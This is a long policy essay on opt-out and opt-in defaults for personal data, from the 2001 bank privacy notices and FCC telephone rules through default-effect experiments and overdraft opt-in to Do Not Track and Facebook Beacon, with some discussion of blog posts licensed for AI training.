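An estimate that about 5 percent of customers opted out soon became the standard figure. American Banker's *Opt-Out Notices Give No One a Thrill* called it "the unofficial industry figure" but did not identify a count behind it. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2004) gave the same rate for the whole financial industry, but it cited the American Banker article and added no new evidence. Bank Director gave a range of 3 to 5 percent "by most estimates".

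Firmer figures come from America's Community Bankers' *ACB Privacy Compliance Survey* (2001). The trade association surveyed its members in October 2001 and received 186 replies. Only 43 of these institutions offered an opt-out, since most of the smaller ones did not share data in ways that required it. The association reported how many fell into each range:

| Bank's assets | Offered an opt-out | Under 1% opted out | 1–5% opted out | More than 5% opted out |
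|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $1–10 billion | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Under $1 billion | 29 | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 43 | 25 | 10 | 8 |

America's Community Bankers emphasised that most of the banks had opt-out rates below 1 percent. This count gives a small savings bank the same weight as one with many times as many customers. None of the four largest banks reported a rate below 1 percent, and two reported more than 5 percent. The share of customers who opted out was therefore probably higher than the count suggests, and 5 percent looks plausible for the bigger institutions. The ranges are too broad to calculate an average, and the banks chose whether to reply.

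Other figures from the time measured slightly different things. BankersOnline's *July 1, 2001 Passes Quietly* (2001) reported that a credit union for Motorola employees had received a little over 100 responses to 54,000 notices, or about 0.2 percent. Cate and Staten's *The Impact of Opt-in Privacy Rules on Retail Credit Markets* reported that by the end of 2000, about 2 percent of the card issuer MBNA's customers had opted out of receiving its own offers by mail, which is different from objecting to the sharing of their data with someone else.

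### Contented customers or unread notices

America's Community Bankers attributed the low opt-out rates to "the trust consumers place in their financial institution". Cate and Staten had similarly argued that because fewer than 3 percent of American adults had used the DMA's opt-out from advertising mail over a decade, the vast majority did not object to reasonable uses of their information. Millions soon joined the Do Not Call registry, which makes that inference doubtful, at least for telephone marketing.

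Survey results also supported the industry. BenefitsPRO's *Consumers satisfied with privacy disclosures SIA finds* (2001) reports on a Harris poll of 1,001 adults for the securities industry's trade association. Of those who remembered getting a notice, 67 percent said they had read it, and 84 percent of those readers said they had understood it. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents approved of the opt-out policy.

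An American Bankers Association telephone survey of 1,000 people had a similar result. Two-thirds of those who remembered getting notices said they had read them. BankersOnline reported from the same survey that 66 percent of all respondents either did not remember a notice or had not read it. Both figures can be correct if only about half of the respondents remembered getting one. The second figure is more relevant to a rule that treats silence as permission, because a bank could share the data of people who had thrown the notice away unopened.

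The bankers' interpretation still has some merit. If a third of consumers read the notices and 5 percent opted out, most readers did not opt out. Some may have found nothing to object to, since many notices came from companies that did not share data with outsiders and offered no opt-out. Others may have read the notices without understanding them, and people are poor judges of whether they have understood a legal document.

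Mark Hochhauser, a readability consultant working with the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, analysed 34 of the notices. American Banker reported that the average one was written for a reader in the third or fourth year of university, at a time when only a quarter of American adults had a degree. Hochhauser also found small type, crowded lines and many negatives, which are a particular problem in a document that asks people to say no. He later extended the work to about 60 notices. Readability scores measure features such as sentence length and cannot show what any customer understood, but they give good reason to doubt the 84 percent who said they had understood the notices.

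*Get Noticed* (Friery and Givens, 2001) classifies about 2,000 inquiries that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse received after its publicity campaign. Around 65 percent came from people who knew very little about the notices, and about 10 percent from people who understood them well. Several people had thrown the notices out as junk mail. One thought the form was for people who wanted the bank to share their information, and that doing nothing would keep it private. Another, who understood the notices, spent two days going through files, then sent ten letters and made five telephone calls.

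Friery and Givens concluded that the low opt-out rate came from ignorance, not approval. Their evidence doesn't establish this for customers in general, because people who write to a privacy group for help are more worried than most and probably more confused. It does show that some customers wanted to object but failed to, and so unwittingly gave their banks the same response as customers who were content.

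Companies could foresee this kind of silence. EPIC cited a court case about new contracts that AT&T had sent to its residential long-distance customers. AT&T had predicted from its research that about a quarter of customers would not open a separate mailing and that only about 30 percent would read the whole agreement. It nevertheless assured them in its covering letter that "there is nothing that you need to do".

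Even within banking, not everyone assumed that customers who didn't opt out trusted their banks. American Banker reported companies' view that these customers might trust them, might not care, or might be ignoring the notices. In the America's Community Bankers survey, 57 percent of the institutions that had received feedback said customers found the notices "not useful", and 3 percent said "very useful". James Chessen, chief economist of the American Bankers Association, told American Banker that what made people "queasy" was sharing with unrelated companies, which was the kind of sharing the opt-out covered.

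The law may have had benefits that opt-out rates do not measure. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, thought the notices long and confusing but defended the Act. According to the FTC's *Summary of Presentation by Peter Swire* (2004), he said that writing the notices had forced companies to examine their own use of data for the first time, and that some discovered they were not doing what they thought they were. On this view, a privacy notice can lead a company to check its own practices even if few customers read it, but that does not show that those customers agreed to anything.

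### North Dakota's vote

In North Dakota, voters could choose the default. The state had protected bank customers' information before the federal Act (Friery 2002, *North Dakota Votes for Opt-In Financial Privacy*), but in 2001 its legislature adopted the federal approach. Under the new law, "customers' silence signaled their permission to go ahead" (Minneapolis Fed, *Voters want their privacy*).

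Voters rejected the law in a referendum on 11 June 2002 by 87,446 to 31,805, according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Financial Information Disclosure* (2002). The 73 percent who voted against it restored the opt-in rule, despite warnings from the financial industry that doing so could seriously harm business.

ThinkAdvisor's *N.D. Voters Kill Opt-Out Info-Sharing Law* (2002) put turnout at under 27 percent of the state's 481,351 voting-age residents, in an election that was also a party primary. People who cared about privacy may have been more likely to vote. But even if every nonvoter was happy with the opt-out law, about 18 percent of all voting-age residents voted against it. That is more than three times the 5 percent of bank customers thought to have opted out nationally.

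The comparison is rough, and nobody has published an opt-out rate for North Dakota's own banks. A single vote changed the rule for every bank in the state, while opting out required a separate response to each notice. Some people who voted for the opt-in rule might also have let their own bank share their information if it had asked. The vote is still better evidence of people's views on the default than the opt-out rate, because voters were asked about it.

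### Telephone records after the ruling

The FCC replaced its rejected telephone rule five weeks after the North Dakota vote. Under its *Implementation of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2002), unless customers opted out, a company could use their calling records to market communications services and share the records for that purpose with affiliates and with outside firms that worked for it or in a joint venture with it. The FCC still required customers to opt in before a company could disclose their records to unrelated companies.

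This time the FCC relied on surveys submitted by the telephone companies. In Cincinnati Bell's survey, 55.5 percent of customers had some concern about the company using their records for targeted marketing, and 17.2 percent were "extremely concerned", yet 81.5 percent wanted to hear about its services. In a survey for Pacific Telesis, 64 percent found this use of their records acceptable and 36 percent did not. The FCC concluded that most customers expected some marketing from their own telephone company. It also thought that companies had reason to behave well because they could lose customers and face FCC penalties.

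That is a reasonable case for opt-out when a company uses the data itself, within a relationship the customer knows about. But a sizeable minority objected, and they might never see the notice. The FCC had followed the trouble with the bank notices and tried to avoid repeating it. It required companies to wait 30 days after sending a notice before inferring consent, to send a reminder every two years, and to provide a free way to opt out at any hour of any day.

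Customers' records were less protected once telephone companies shared them with outside firms. The FCC had required these firms to sign confidentiality agreements, but the 1996 Act did not bind them as it bound telephone companies. In 2005 EPIC asked for stricter rules because data brokers were selling people's calling records online. It suspected that some brokers got the records by impersonating customers or bribing insiders. Congress made such methods a crime in 2006. In 2007 the FCC required telephone companies to get a customer's opt-in consent before giving that customer's records to a joint venture partner or contractor for marketing.

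The companies had proposed to rely on contracts, which they could end if a partner lost or misused the records. The FCC rejected this because, by the time a company ends a contract, "the damage is already inflicted upon the customer". Automattic's promise to ask its partners to delete posts when a user objects late has a similar weakness.

Telephone and cable companies challenged the 2007 rule on free-speech grounds and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. FCC* (2009). They accepted that Congress could require customers' approval and disputed only its form. They argued that nobody had shown their partners leaking records. The court replied that giving a customer's records to an outsider without consent was itself an invasion of privacy, whatever the outsider did next. It rejected the Tenth Circuit's narrow view of privacy as protection from embarrassment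 and described privacy as control over who receives one's information. It also considered opt-out "only marginally less intrusive" on speech than opt-in.

The two courts disagreed about how much evidence the government needed, but they were reviewing different rules. The 1998 rule limited what a telephone company could do with its own records, while the 2007 rule applied only when the records went to outside marketers. The D.C. Circuit relied on that difference and on evidence that customers were less willing to have their information shared with third parties than with affiliates. After 2009, telephone companies could still treat silence as permission for their own marketing of communications services, but they needed a customer's agreement before giving calling records to an outside marketing partner.

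## Why most people stay with the default: theory and experiments since 2001

Bankers attributed the low opt-out rates of 2001 to trust, privacy groups to confusion, and Jeffrey Lacker, research director at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, to indifference. Later experiments and theory give good reasons to doubt another of Lacker's arguments, that the amount of sharing should be the same whether the law required opt-out or opt-in. If he was right, most of the argument over defaults has been pointless.

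### Lacker's case that the rule should not matter

Lacker treated privacy as a feature of a bank account, like a CD player in a car. Some customers will pay for it, and others would rather have the money. Suppose a bank can earn $5 by sharing one customer's information. It would pay that customer up to $5 not to object under an opt-out rule, or up to $5 for permission under an opt-in rule. Competition keeps the bank from pocketing the $5, because a rival could win its customers by passing the money on through lower fees or better interest rates. A customer who values privacy at $8 would turn the money down under either rule, and one who values it at $2 would accept a good enough offer, so the same people's information ends up shared.

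The reasoning resembles a theorem associated with the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who holds a right, the parties will trade until they reach an efficient result, whoever held the right at the start.

Lacker's conclusion holds only if bargaining is easy, customers are informed and the deal affects no one else, and he defended each assumption. Federal rules made banks offer a reasonable way to object, such as a toll-free number or a card with a box to tick, so he considered the effort of opting out negligible. He expected notices to become clearer, since some banks were already working on them. He saw no effect on third parties, because sharing one customer's information "affects that consumer's privacy but not the privacy of other consumers".

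### When a bargain costs more than it is worth

Lacker noted that banks did not appear to be paying customers for permission. He took this as a sign that the information was worth little, and the prices he collected support that view. In early 2001, renting a list of people who had bought merchandise cost 8 to 13 cents a name. One large credit bureau charged 1.65 to 4 cents a name for each mailing, plus small extra charges for details such as net worth.

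But at those prices hardly any bargain is worth making. A first-class stamp cost 34 cents at the time. A customer might value privacy at $1.50, while the bank would gain 10 cents by sharing the customer's data and the form would take $2 worth of the customer's time to find, read and return. Under an opt-out rule, the customer sensibly does nothing and loses $1.50, while the bank gains 10 cents. Under an opt-in rule, the bank cannot offer enough to get permission, so it doesn't share the data. The rule decides the outcome even though the customer is fully informed.

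Lacker answered that such people have little at stake, since anyone who valued their privacy above the trouble of objecting would object. This limits what an informed customer can lose to one company, to $2 in the example. However, the bank's gain is smaller still, and the customer may face the same choice with a dozen companies. If sharing were instead worth $1 to the bank and privacy only 20 cents to the customer, an opt-in rule could block a worthwhile exchange because asking costs too much. Bargaining costs therefore make the choice of rule matter, but they don't favour the same rule in every market.

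Lacker supported his reading of the bank figures with the Direct Marketing Association's opt-out lists. About 4.2 million people had joined its telephone list, equal to 4.2 percent of households with a telephone, and 4 million had joined its mail list, equal to 3.8 percent of all households. All these rates were close to 5 percent, which suggested to him that a small group cared about privacy and everyone else was more or less indifferent. Millions of people joined the National Do Not Call Registry in 2003, which showed that the association's telephone list had not included everyone who minded sales calls.

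### Experiments with consent questions

Customers also need to know that they are making a choice. *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) cited a survey in which 69 percent of US internet users did not know how they had got onto email distribution lists. The paper then tested whether the form of a consent question changes the answer when people do see it.

In the first experiment, they asked 277 members of an online research panel whether they could contact them about more health surveys. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of a tick-box question:

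| Wording | Box at the start | Default | Agreed to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify me about more health surveys | Empty | No contact | 48.2% |
| Notify me about more health surveys | Ticked | Contact | 73.8% |
| Do NOT notify me about more health surveys | Ticked | No contact | 69.2% |
| Do NOT notify me about more health surveys | Empty | Contact | 96.3% |

Agreement was 48.2 percent with the usual opt-in form, an empty box beside a positive sentence, and 96.3 percent with the usual opt-out form, an empty box beside a negative sentence. The two forms differ in both wording and default. With the wording held constant, changing the default moved agreement by about 26 or 27 percentage points, and the wording accounts for the rest of the gap.

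The second experiment, with 235 people from the same panel, used "yes" and "no" buttons and included versions in which neither was preselected. With positive wording, 59.9 percent agreed to be contacted when the default was no contact, 88.5 percent when there was no default, and 89.2 percent when the default was contact. Here the share who agreed under the opt-in default was far below the share who were willing when they had to answer for themselves, while the share under the opt-out default was close to it.

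That is a point in favour of opt-out, but it depends on who is answering. These people had already joined a panel to take surveys, so most were likely to want more surveys. Johnson and colleagues warned against applying the result to privacy choices or to people who had not volunteered. They also found no evidence that education or online experience made people less susceptible to how the question was asked.

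Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the second experiment in *Defaults versus framing* (2023) and found no general default effect. They published their analysis plan in advance and recruited 1,920 Americans through Amazon's online labour market. Overall, 60.5 percent agreed under the opt-out versions and 61.1 percent under the opt-in versions. Wording had a large effect, with agreement at 91.7 percent for the positive sentence and 28.9 percent for the negative one.

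Such a large gap is hard to explain by differences in what people wanted. Many may have wanted more surveys and clicked "yes" without noticing that the sentence began "Do NOT". With the clearer positive wording, there was a small default effect, at 93.1 percent against 88.6 percent. Chandrashekar and colleagues did not repeat the tick-box experiment, which is closer to how websites usually ask.

They did reproduce a better-known result about organ donation. When they told people to imagine moving to a new state, 73.5 percent agreed to be donors if donation was the default and 62.5 percent if it was not. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein had reported 82 and 42 percent in 2003. An effect of 11 points is substantial for a question that everybody saw and could answer with one click, but the original estimate of 40 points was probably much too high.

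### The average effect and the dispute over nudges

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in conditions, with 73,675 participants in total. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the opt-out version raised take-up by an average of 27 percentage points. Across all the studies, the average gap between the two groups was 0.68 standard deviations, or about two-thirds of the usual spread of outcomes within each group.

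The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and two were clearly negative. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. A company or a regulator could not expect its own form to produce the same 27-point effect.

Studies that find no effect may also be less likely to be published, which would make the average effect in published studies too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature. They advised caution because one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

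Mertens and colleagues (2022) estimated the average effect of "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open, at 0.43 standard deviations. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and reminders and clearer labels are others. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and reduced the average to 0.04. Despite their title, they called the evidence undecided for the category that contains defaults and other changes to how options are arranged. The corrected average for that category was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43.

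Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, objected to both averages. The largest food effect in the data came from a study in which a cafeteria served larger portions of pasta on some days and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, one of the researchers who ran the study, told them it had involved no nudging. Averaging its result with the effect of rearranging a vegetarian menu does not help predict what the next intervention will do. They considered the effect of defaults well established, and suggested that researchers might neglect to study it because the answer seemed too obvious.

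Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gave a statistical reason to doubt the near-zero figure. About 91 percent of the observed effects were positive, but the correction assumed that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve were centred near zero, there would have to be many unpublished negative results. The same data would also fit if most nudges had very little effect and a few had a large one. Replication Index estimated that about 72 percent of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

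There is still good evidence that default effects exist, but no single figure describes their size. The size of any particular effect is uncertain until someone measures it.

### Effort, recommendation and loss

Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three reasons why people stay with a default. Staying takes less effort than switching. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice. And they may treat it as something they already have, so changing it feels like giving something up. This last reason depends on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

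Two trained coders rated how strongly each cause was likely to have operated in each study. Defaults had larger effects where they looked more like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies had varied it much. Outside the laboratory, effort can vary widely. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. The rush to the Do Not Call registry also suggests that effort matters.

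A recommendation influences people only if they trust its source. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues, found that defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Automattic's assurances about its AI partners may have persuaded some users to leave the setting alone and given others a reason to object.

Loss aversion probably made Automattic users who heard the news more likely to opt out. As far as most of them knew, nobody had been selling their posts to AI developers, so opting out would have felt like keeping things as they were. The same is true of most retroactive changes. When people stay with a default that a company has just imposed on old data, the effort of opting out and ignorance of the change are more likely explanations than attachment to the default.

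*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one of them with a nationally representative sample. Defaults influenced people more when they decided quickly, and had little or no effect when they took longer. A user who clicks past a privacy notice to get to a blog is deciding quickly. But all these experiments showed every participant a question, so they can't measure the group of users who keep a default because they never saw the setting, which may be several menus deep.

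### What a 4.5 percent opt-out rate can mean

The opt-out rate depends on how many people notice the setting, how many of those object, and how many of the objectors act. Take a blogging service with 10,000 users, and suppose that 30 percent notice the setting, 60 percent of those object, and 25 percent of the objectors get as far as changing it. The opt-out rate, measured over all users, is

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent.

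So 450 people opt out and the company may use the posts of the other 9,550. Now suppose the company had used an opt-in rule, with the same users and the same chance of acting. The 40 percent who do not object are willing to share, and the opt-in rate, again measured over all users, is

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

The company is allowed to use the posts of 300 people. Participation falls from 95.5 percent to 3 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. If the users who noticed are typical of the rest, requiring everyone to answer would lead 40 percent to agree, which is far from the participation rate under either rule.

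The calculation can be run backwards. Someone who knows only that 4.5 percent opted out can divide that rate by the share who noticed and the share of objectors who acted. The answer is the level of objection, again assuming that those who noticed are typical:

| Noticed the setting | Objectors who acted | Objection implied by a 4.5% opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |
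| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 25% | 60% |
| 20% | 25% | 90% |

Any level of objection from 4.5 percent upwards can produce the same opt-out rate. The company's executives may believe the top row applies and its critics the bottom one, but the rate alone is not enough to tell which row is correct. The rate of about 5 percent for the 2001 bank notices can be interpreted in the same range of ways.

A low opt-in rate is just as ambiguous. If 3 percent of users opt in, the share who are willing could be anywhere from 3 percent to nearly all. A company could find out by asking a random sample of users, with no answer selected in advance, and requiring a reply. The survey would cost little compared with a licensing deal, but it might show that few users are willing.

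The 3 percent figure also depends on the unrealistic assumption that the company would try no harder to reach people under an opt-in rule. A company that wants the data has good reason to advertise an opt-in setting, because it gets no data from users who don't notice it, whereas it gains nothing by drawing attention to an opt-out setting. If 90 percent of users noticed and half of the willing ones among them acted, the opt-in rate in the example would rise to 18 percent. The U S West trial had already shown that agreement depends strongly on how a company asks.

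### Bank overdrafts and the opt-in that banks talked people into

The law professor Lauren Willis (2013) argued in *When Nudges Fail* that protective defaults often fail when a company opposes them and can reach the people they protect. Her main example was overdraft coverage, in which a bank lets through a payment larger than the customer's balance and charges a fee.

From 2010, US banks could not charge overdraft fees on cash withdrawals or one-off debit card purchases until the customer had agreed to the coverage. In the terms used for personal data, this was an opt-in rule, although Willis describes customers who agreed as "opting out" of the legal default. Regulators chose the rule partly because of research on retirement savings. In one study, participation rose above 85 percent, nearly double the earlier rate, when employers enrolled new staff automatically. Regulators expected bank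 customers to stay with their default too.

Banks risked losing fees on these two kinds of transaction, which by one estimate had brought in $20 billion in 2009. In an earlier federal study, the 14 percent of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90 percent of all overdraft fees, so banks knew which customers to pursue. They telephoned frequent overdrafters, approached them in branches and stationed staff beside cash machines. Some online customers could not reach their accounts until they clicked "yes" or "no". One bank's advertisement urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, which made agreeing look like a way to keep what they had.

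The effort worked best on the customers the rule was meant to protect. A federal study of several large banks found these opt-in rates:

| Customers | Opted in |
|---|---|
| All accounts, end of 2010 | 15% |
| More than ten overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 45% |
| The same group at the most successful banks | 66% |
| New accounts at some of the banks, by 2012 | Over 50% |

Much of this agreement was poorly informed. In one survey of people who had opted in, nearly two-thirds said they had done so partly to avoid bounced cheques, which the rule did not affect. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, though no such fee existed. Almost half had agreed at least partly to make the marketing stop. In another survey, more than half of the people who had paid an overdraft fee on a card transaction did not believe they had agreed to the coverage.

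Willis somewhat overstates the failure. At the end of 2010, 85 percent of accounts in the federal study were still without the coverage, as were more than half of the heaviest users. Willis also cites an estimate that total overdraft revenue had fallen by less than 15 percent, but that total includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which banks could still charge without asking. Fees covered by the rule may well have fallen further. The default protected many people, but fewer frequent overdrafters than regulators had hoped.

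She identifies four conditions under which a protective default is likely to give way: a company strongly opposes it, the company has access to the people concerned, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. A platform that wants to license posts has access to its users whenever they log in, and few users are likely to have settled views about AI training. A bank could earn $30 or more from each overdraft, while one person's blog posts are probably worth very little, so a platform would have less reason to pursue each user individually. It could still show everyone a confusing prompt at almost no cost.

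Her evidence also weakens a common argument for opt-in, that a recorded "yes" shows consent better than silence does. This is true only if the person understood the question. Some of the bank customers who agreed understood less about what they were permitting than a Tumblr user who read the announcement and decided to leave the setting unchanged.

### Whose data a default collects

Defaults also affect which people end up in the data. In the example with 10,000 users, the opt-out data covers 9,550 people, of whom 5,550, or 58 percent, object. That is close to the 60 percent who object in the whole population, so the data represents users' views quite well, but it includes most of the people who would have refused. The opt-in data covers 300 people, none of whom object. All of them noticed a setting and changed it, and such people may write about different things from everyone else.

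This is a serious argument for opt-out if a developer wants training data that reflects how people in general write, but it concerns only the quality of the data, not permission to use it. Opt-out also doesn't remove the bias completely. If AI opt-outs follow the pattern of the Do Not Call registry, the writers who opt out will be disproportionately well off and well educated.

In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), Tesary Lin and Avner Strulov-Shlain asked people how much money they would want for sharing their Facebook data, and experimentally varied the default and the range of prices on offer. People asked for 14 to 22 percent less under an opt-out default than under an opt-in one. They asked for 37 to 53 percent less when shown prices from $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100.

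The presentation that collected the most data did not always collect the most representative data. In some groups, the people who placed a low value on their privacy were also the easiest to influence, so a persuasive default brought in more people who were already likely to share and left reluctant people more underrepresented. A default strong enough to bring in nearly everyone could make the data more representative, because few people were missing. A company therefore cannot assume that a larger data set is more representative without knowing who responded to the default.

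### Data that gives away other people

When a company uses data to make predictions, the weakest part of Lacker's argument is his claim that sharing affects only the customer who shares. One person's data often contains information about others, because relatives share genes, friends share tastes, and people in the same town or line of work tend to have similar habits. Economists call the effect on people who took no part in the exchange a data externality.

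*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how one user's data can reveal information about another. A simplified version has two users, Ana and Ben, and a platform that wants to estimate a trait of each. The two traits have correlation ρ, and the platform's initial uncertainty about each, measured as variance, is 1. If Ana shares data that reveals her own trait exactly, the platform's uncertainty about Ben falls to 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, this removes 81 percent of the uncertainty about Ben, and he can protect only the remaining 19 percent by refusing to share his own data.

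Suppose Ana and Ben would each want $10 to give up all their privacy. Once one has shared, the other has only $1.90 worth of privacy left to protect and will sell for that. The platform can therefore get both sets of data for $1.90 each, although each person would have demanded $10 if the other had not shared. An observer who reasoned as Lacker did would see the low price and conclude that neither cared much about privacy.

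Acemoglu and colleagues found that rival platforms still pay too little for data and collect too much of it, and that competition can even leave people worse off. The harm arises when people value their privacy more than a platform values their data, but sharing is efficient otherwise. Some data externalities are also good, as when patients' records help doctors treat others.

How much a blogger gains by opting out depends on what they object to. A blogger who does not want a model to reproduce a particular poem has good reason to opt out early, since a developer that never receives the poem from the platform cannot train on that copy. But opting out does almost nothing for a blogger who dislikes the idea of a machine that can write like a blogger. A model learns ordinary style and common knowledge from so many writers that leaving out one blog barely changes it. That blogger might reasonably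 ignore the setting and still vote for a rule that kept everyone's posts out, much as North Dakota's voters chose an opt-in rule for their banks.

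## Online advertising and changed terms of service, 2004–2024

Telemarketers and banks could record an objection beside a telephone number or a customer's name. Online advertising companies usually identified a person only by their web browser, so they recorded the objection in the browser, where it was easily lost.

Online advertising companies tracked people with cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website, or a company whose ads appear on the site, stores in a visitor's browser and reads again later. A company that supplies ads to thousands of sites can recognise the same browser on each of them and compile a history of the pages it loads there. By default, companies in the United States could use these histories to choose ads unless the person objected.

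### Opt-out cookies

In 2010 the American advertising industry set up AdChoices, a central opt-out from behavioural advertising, meaning ads chosen based on browsing history. People could click a small icon on an ad to reach a website where they could opt out. Each participating company then stored an opt-out cookie in the person's browser. When the company next had an ad to show in that browser, it read the cookie and ignored the browsing history.

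The opt-out was itself stored in a cookie, so anyone who cleared their cookies deleted it, and the companies went back to treating that person as willing. People who worry about tracking are probably more likely than others to clear their cookies, and so to lose their opt-outs. The opt-out also covered only one browser, so someone with a phone, a home computer and an office computer had to repeat it on each. In AdExchanger's *The State Of Opt-Outs*, the Stanford privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer called the cookie a "boneheaded means of implementing consumer choice". An entry on the Do Not Call registry, by contrast, can last for decades.

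Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, measured how many people opted out through AdChoices, using transaction data from an ad exchange, an automated market where websites sell advertising space. Users who had opted out accounted for only 0.23 percent of American ad impressions (single displays of an ad), or about one in 435. Results for the European Union and Canada were broadly similar.

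This figure is a share of ads rather than people, so it only approximates the opt-out rate. Someone who objected and later cleared their cookies would look like someone who had never objected, and someone who installed an ad blocker would hardly appear in the data. Even if the share of people who opted out were ten times as high, it would still be less than half the roughly 5 percent commonly cited for the 2001 bank notices. Users who opted out tended to be more technologically sophisticated, and rates were higher in older and wealthier cities.

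Ads shown to opted-out users brought in 52 percent less revenue than comparable ads shown to users who allowed behavioural targeting. Johnson, Shriver and Du put the loss at about $8.58 in ad spending for each American who opted out, which fell on publishers and the exchange. With so few objectors, the total cost was tiny. If 0.23 percent of ads lose 52 percent of their value, total revenue falls by

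0.0023 × 0.52 = 0.0012, or about 0.12 percent.

The cost of an opt-in default is much harder to estimate. *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, presents the 52 percent as what publishers lose when opt-outs eliminate cookies. But the study compared a few untracked users with a large majority whom advertisers could still track. Advertisers that avoid untracked users today can spend the money on tracked ones instead. If nearly everyone were untracked, some of that money would presumably go to ads shown to untracked users.

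Another estimate of tracking's value is far lower. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the FTC, cited a preliminary paper by Veronica Marotta and colleagues which suggested that targeted ads earned only 4 percent more than ads matched to the content of the page (*Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, 2025). He cited it as an exception to a longer list of studies that found large benefits from targeting. Publishers had reason to fear an opt-in rule, but nobody knew whether it would cost them half their revenue or very little.

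### Do Not Track

In 2007 privacy groups proposed a Do Not Track list modelled on the Do Not Call registry. Researchers later turned the idea into a browser signal. When a user switched the setting on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent for a page, image or ad. Clearing cookies did not remove the signal, and companies received it whether or not they had joined an industry programme. FTC staff endorsed the idea in December 2010, and by the end of 2012 all the major browsers offered the setting.

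The companies that received the Do Not Track signal never agreed on what it meant. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group in 2011 to define it. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting a person's browsing history across sites. Advertisers were willing to stop using that history to choose ads, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as counting views, detecting fraud and doing market research. Under the advertisers' definition, a company could honour the signal and still keep much of the data that users were trying to withhold.

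No federal law required companies to respond to the Do Not Track signal. From 2014 California made websites disclose how they responded, but a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. The FTC could act against a company that broke a promise to honour the signal, which gave companies a reason not to make one.

The dispute over defaults began in 2012. In February the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry body behind AdChoices, promised at a White House event that its members would honour browser signals that users had chosen to send. In May Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. Roy Fielding, an editor of the draft standard, wrote a patch that made the widely used Apache web server software ignore the signal from that browser. In October the alliance told its members that they did not have to honour signals that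 a browser maker had switched on.

The advertisers were right that a company receiving the signal from Internet Explorer could not tell whether the user objected to tracking or had just accepted Microsoft's settings. But a company that received no signal from another browser also could not tell whether the user was willing to be tracked or had never seen the setting. The industry considered a user's failure to change the default too ambiguous to count as an objection, but still counted it as permission. The two positions are consistent if one believes that tracking is harmless and that people should have to make an effort to refuse it.

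Money was probably a factor too. Honouring the AdChoices opt-out cost the industry about a tenth of one percent of revenue because hardly anyone used it. A signal switched on in one of the most widely used browsers would have covered a large share of the audience. Companies free to ignore an opt-out have little reason to keep honouring it once many people use it.

The Digital Advertising Alliance left the Do Not Track working group in 2013. Microsoft stopped sending the Do Not Track signal by default in 2015, but the standard still failed, and the World Wide Web Consortium closed the group in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year because trackers could use the signal to help recognise a browser. California later gave legal force to a different browser signal.

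### Facebook Beacon

Facebook introduced Beacon in November 2007 with 44 partner websites, including shops and a cinema ticket seller. When a Facebook user bought something on a partner site, the site sent Facebook a record of the purchase. A small box appeared for a few seconds and let the user stop Facebook from telling their friends. If the user missed or ignored the box, Facebook treated the user as willing to share the purchase.

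Sean Lane bought a diamond ring from Overstock as a surprise for his wife, and she learned about it from Facebook. The campaign group MoveOn started a petition on 20 November that gathered more than 50,000 supporters in about ten days. Some companies, including Overstock, withdrew or held back. On 29 November, just over three weeks after launching Beacon, Facebook changed it to publish a purchase only if the user agreed. On 5 December Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised and let users turn Beacon off completely.

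The new opt-in rule covered only what friends could see. Partner sites kept sending data to Facebook. A security researcher found that they did so even when users had declined to share a purchase or had logged out of Facebook. Facebook promised not to store data about purchases that users refused to share, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that promise.

Lane and other users sued Facebook in 2008. Facebook agreed to close Beacon in 2009 and pay $9.5 million. Most of the money went to set up a privacy foundation. The rest went mainly to lawyers and costs, with small awards to the plaintiffs. Millions of other users in the class received no money. A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge the following year.

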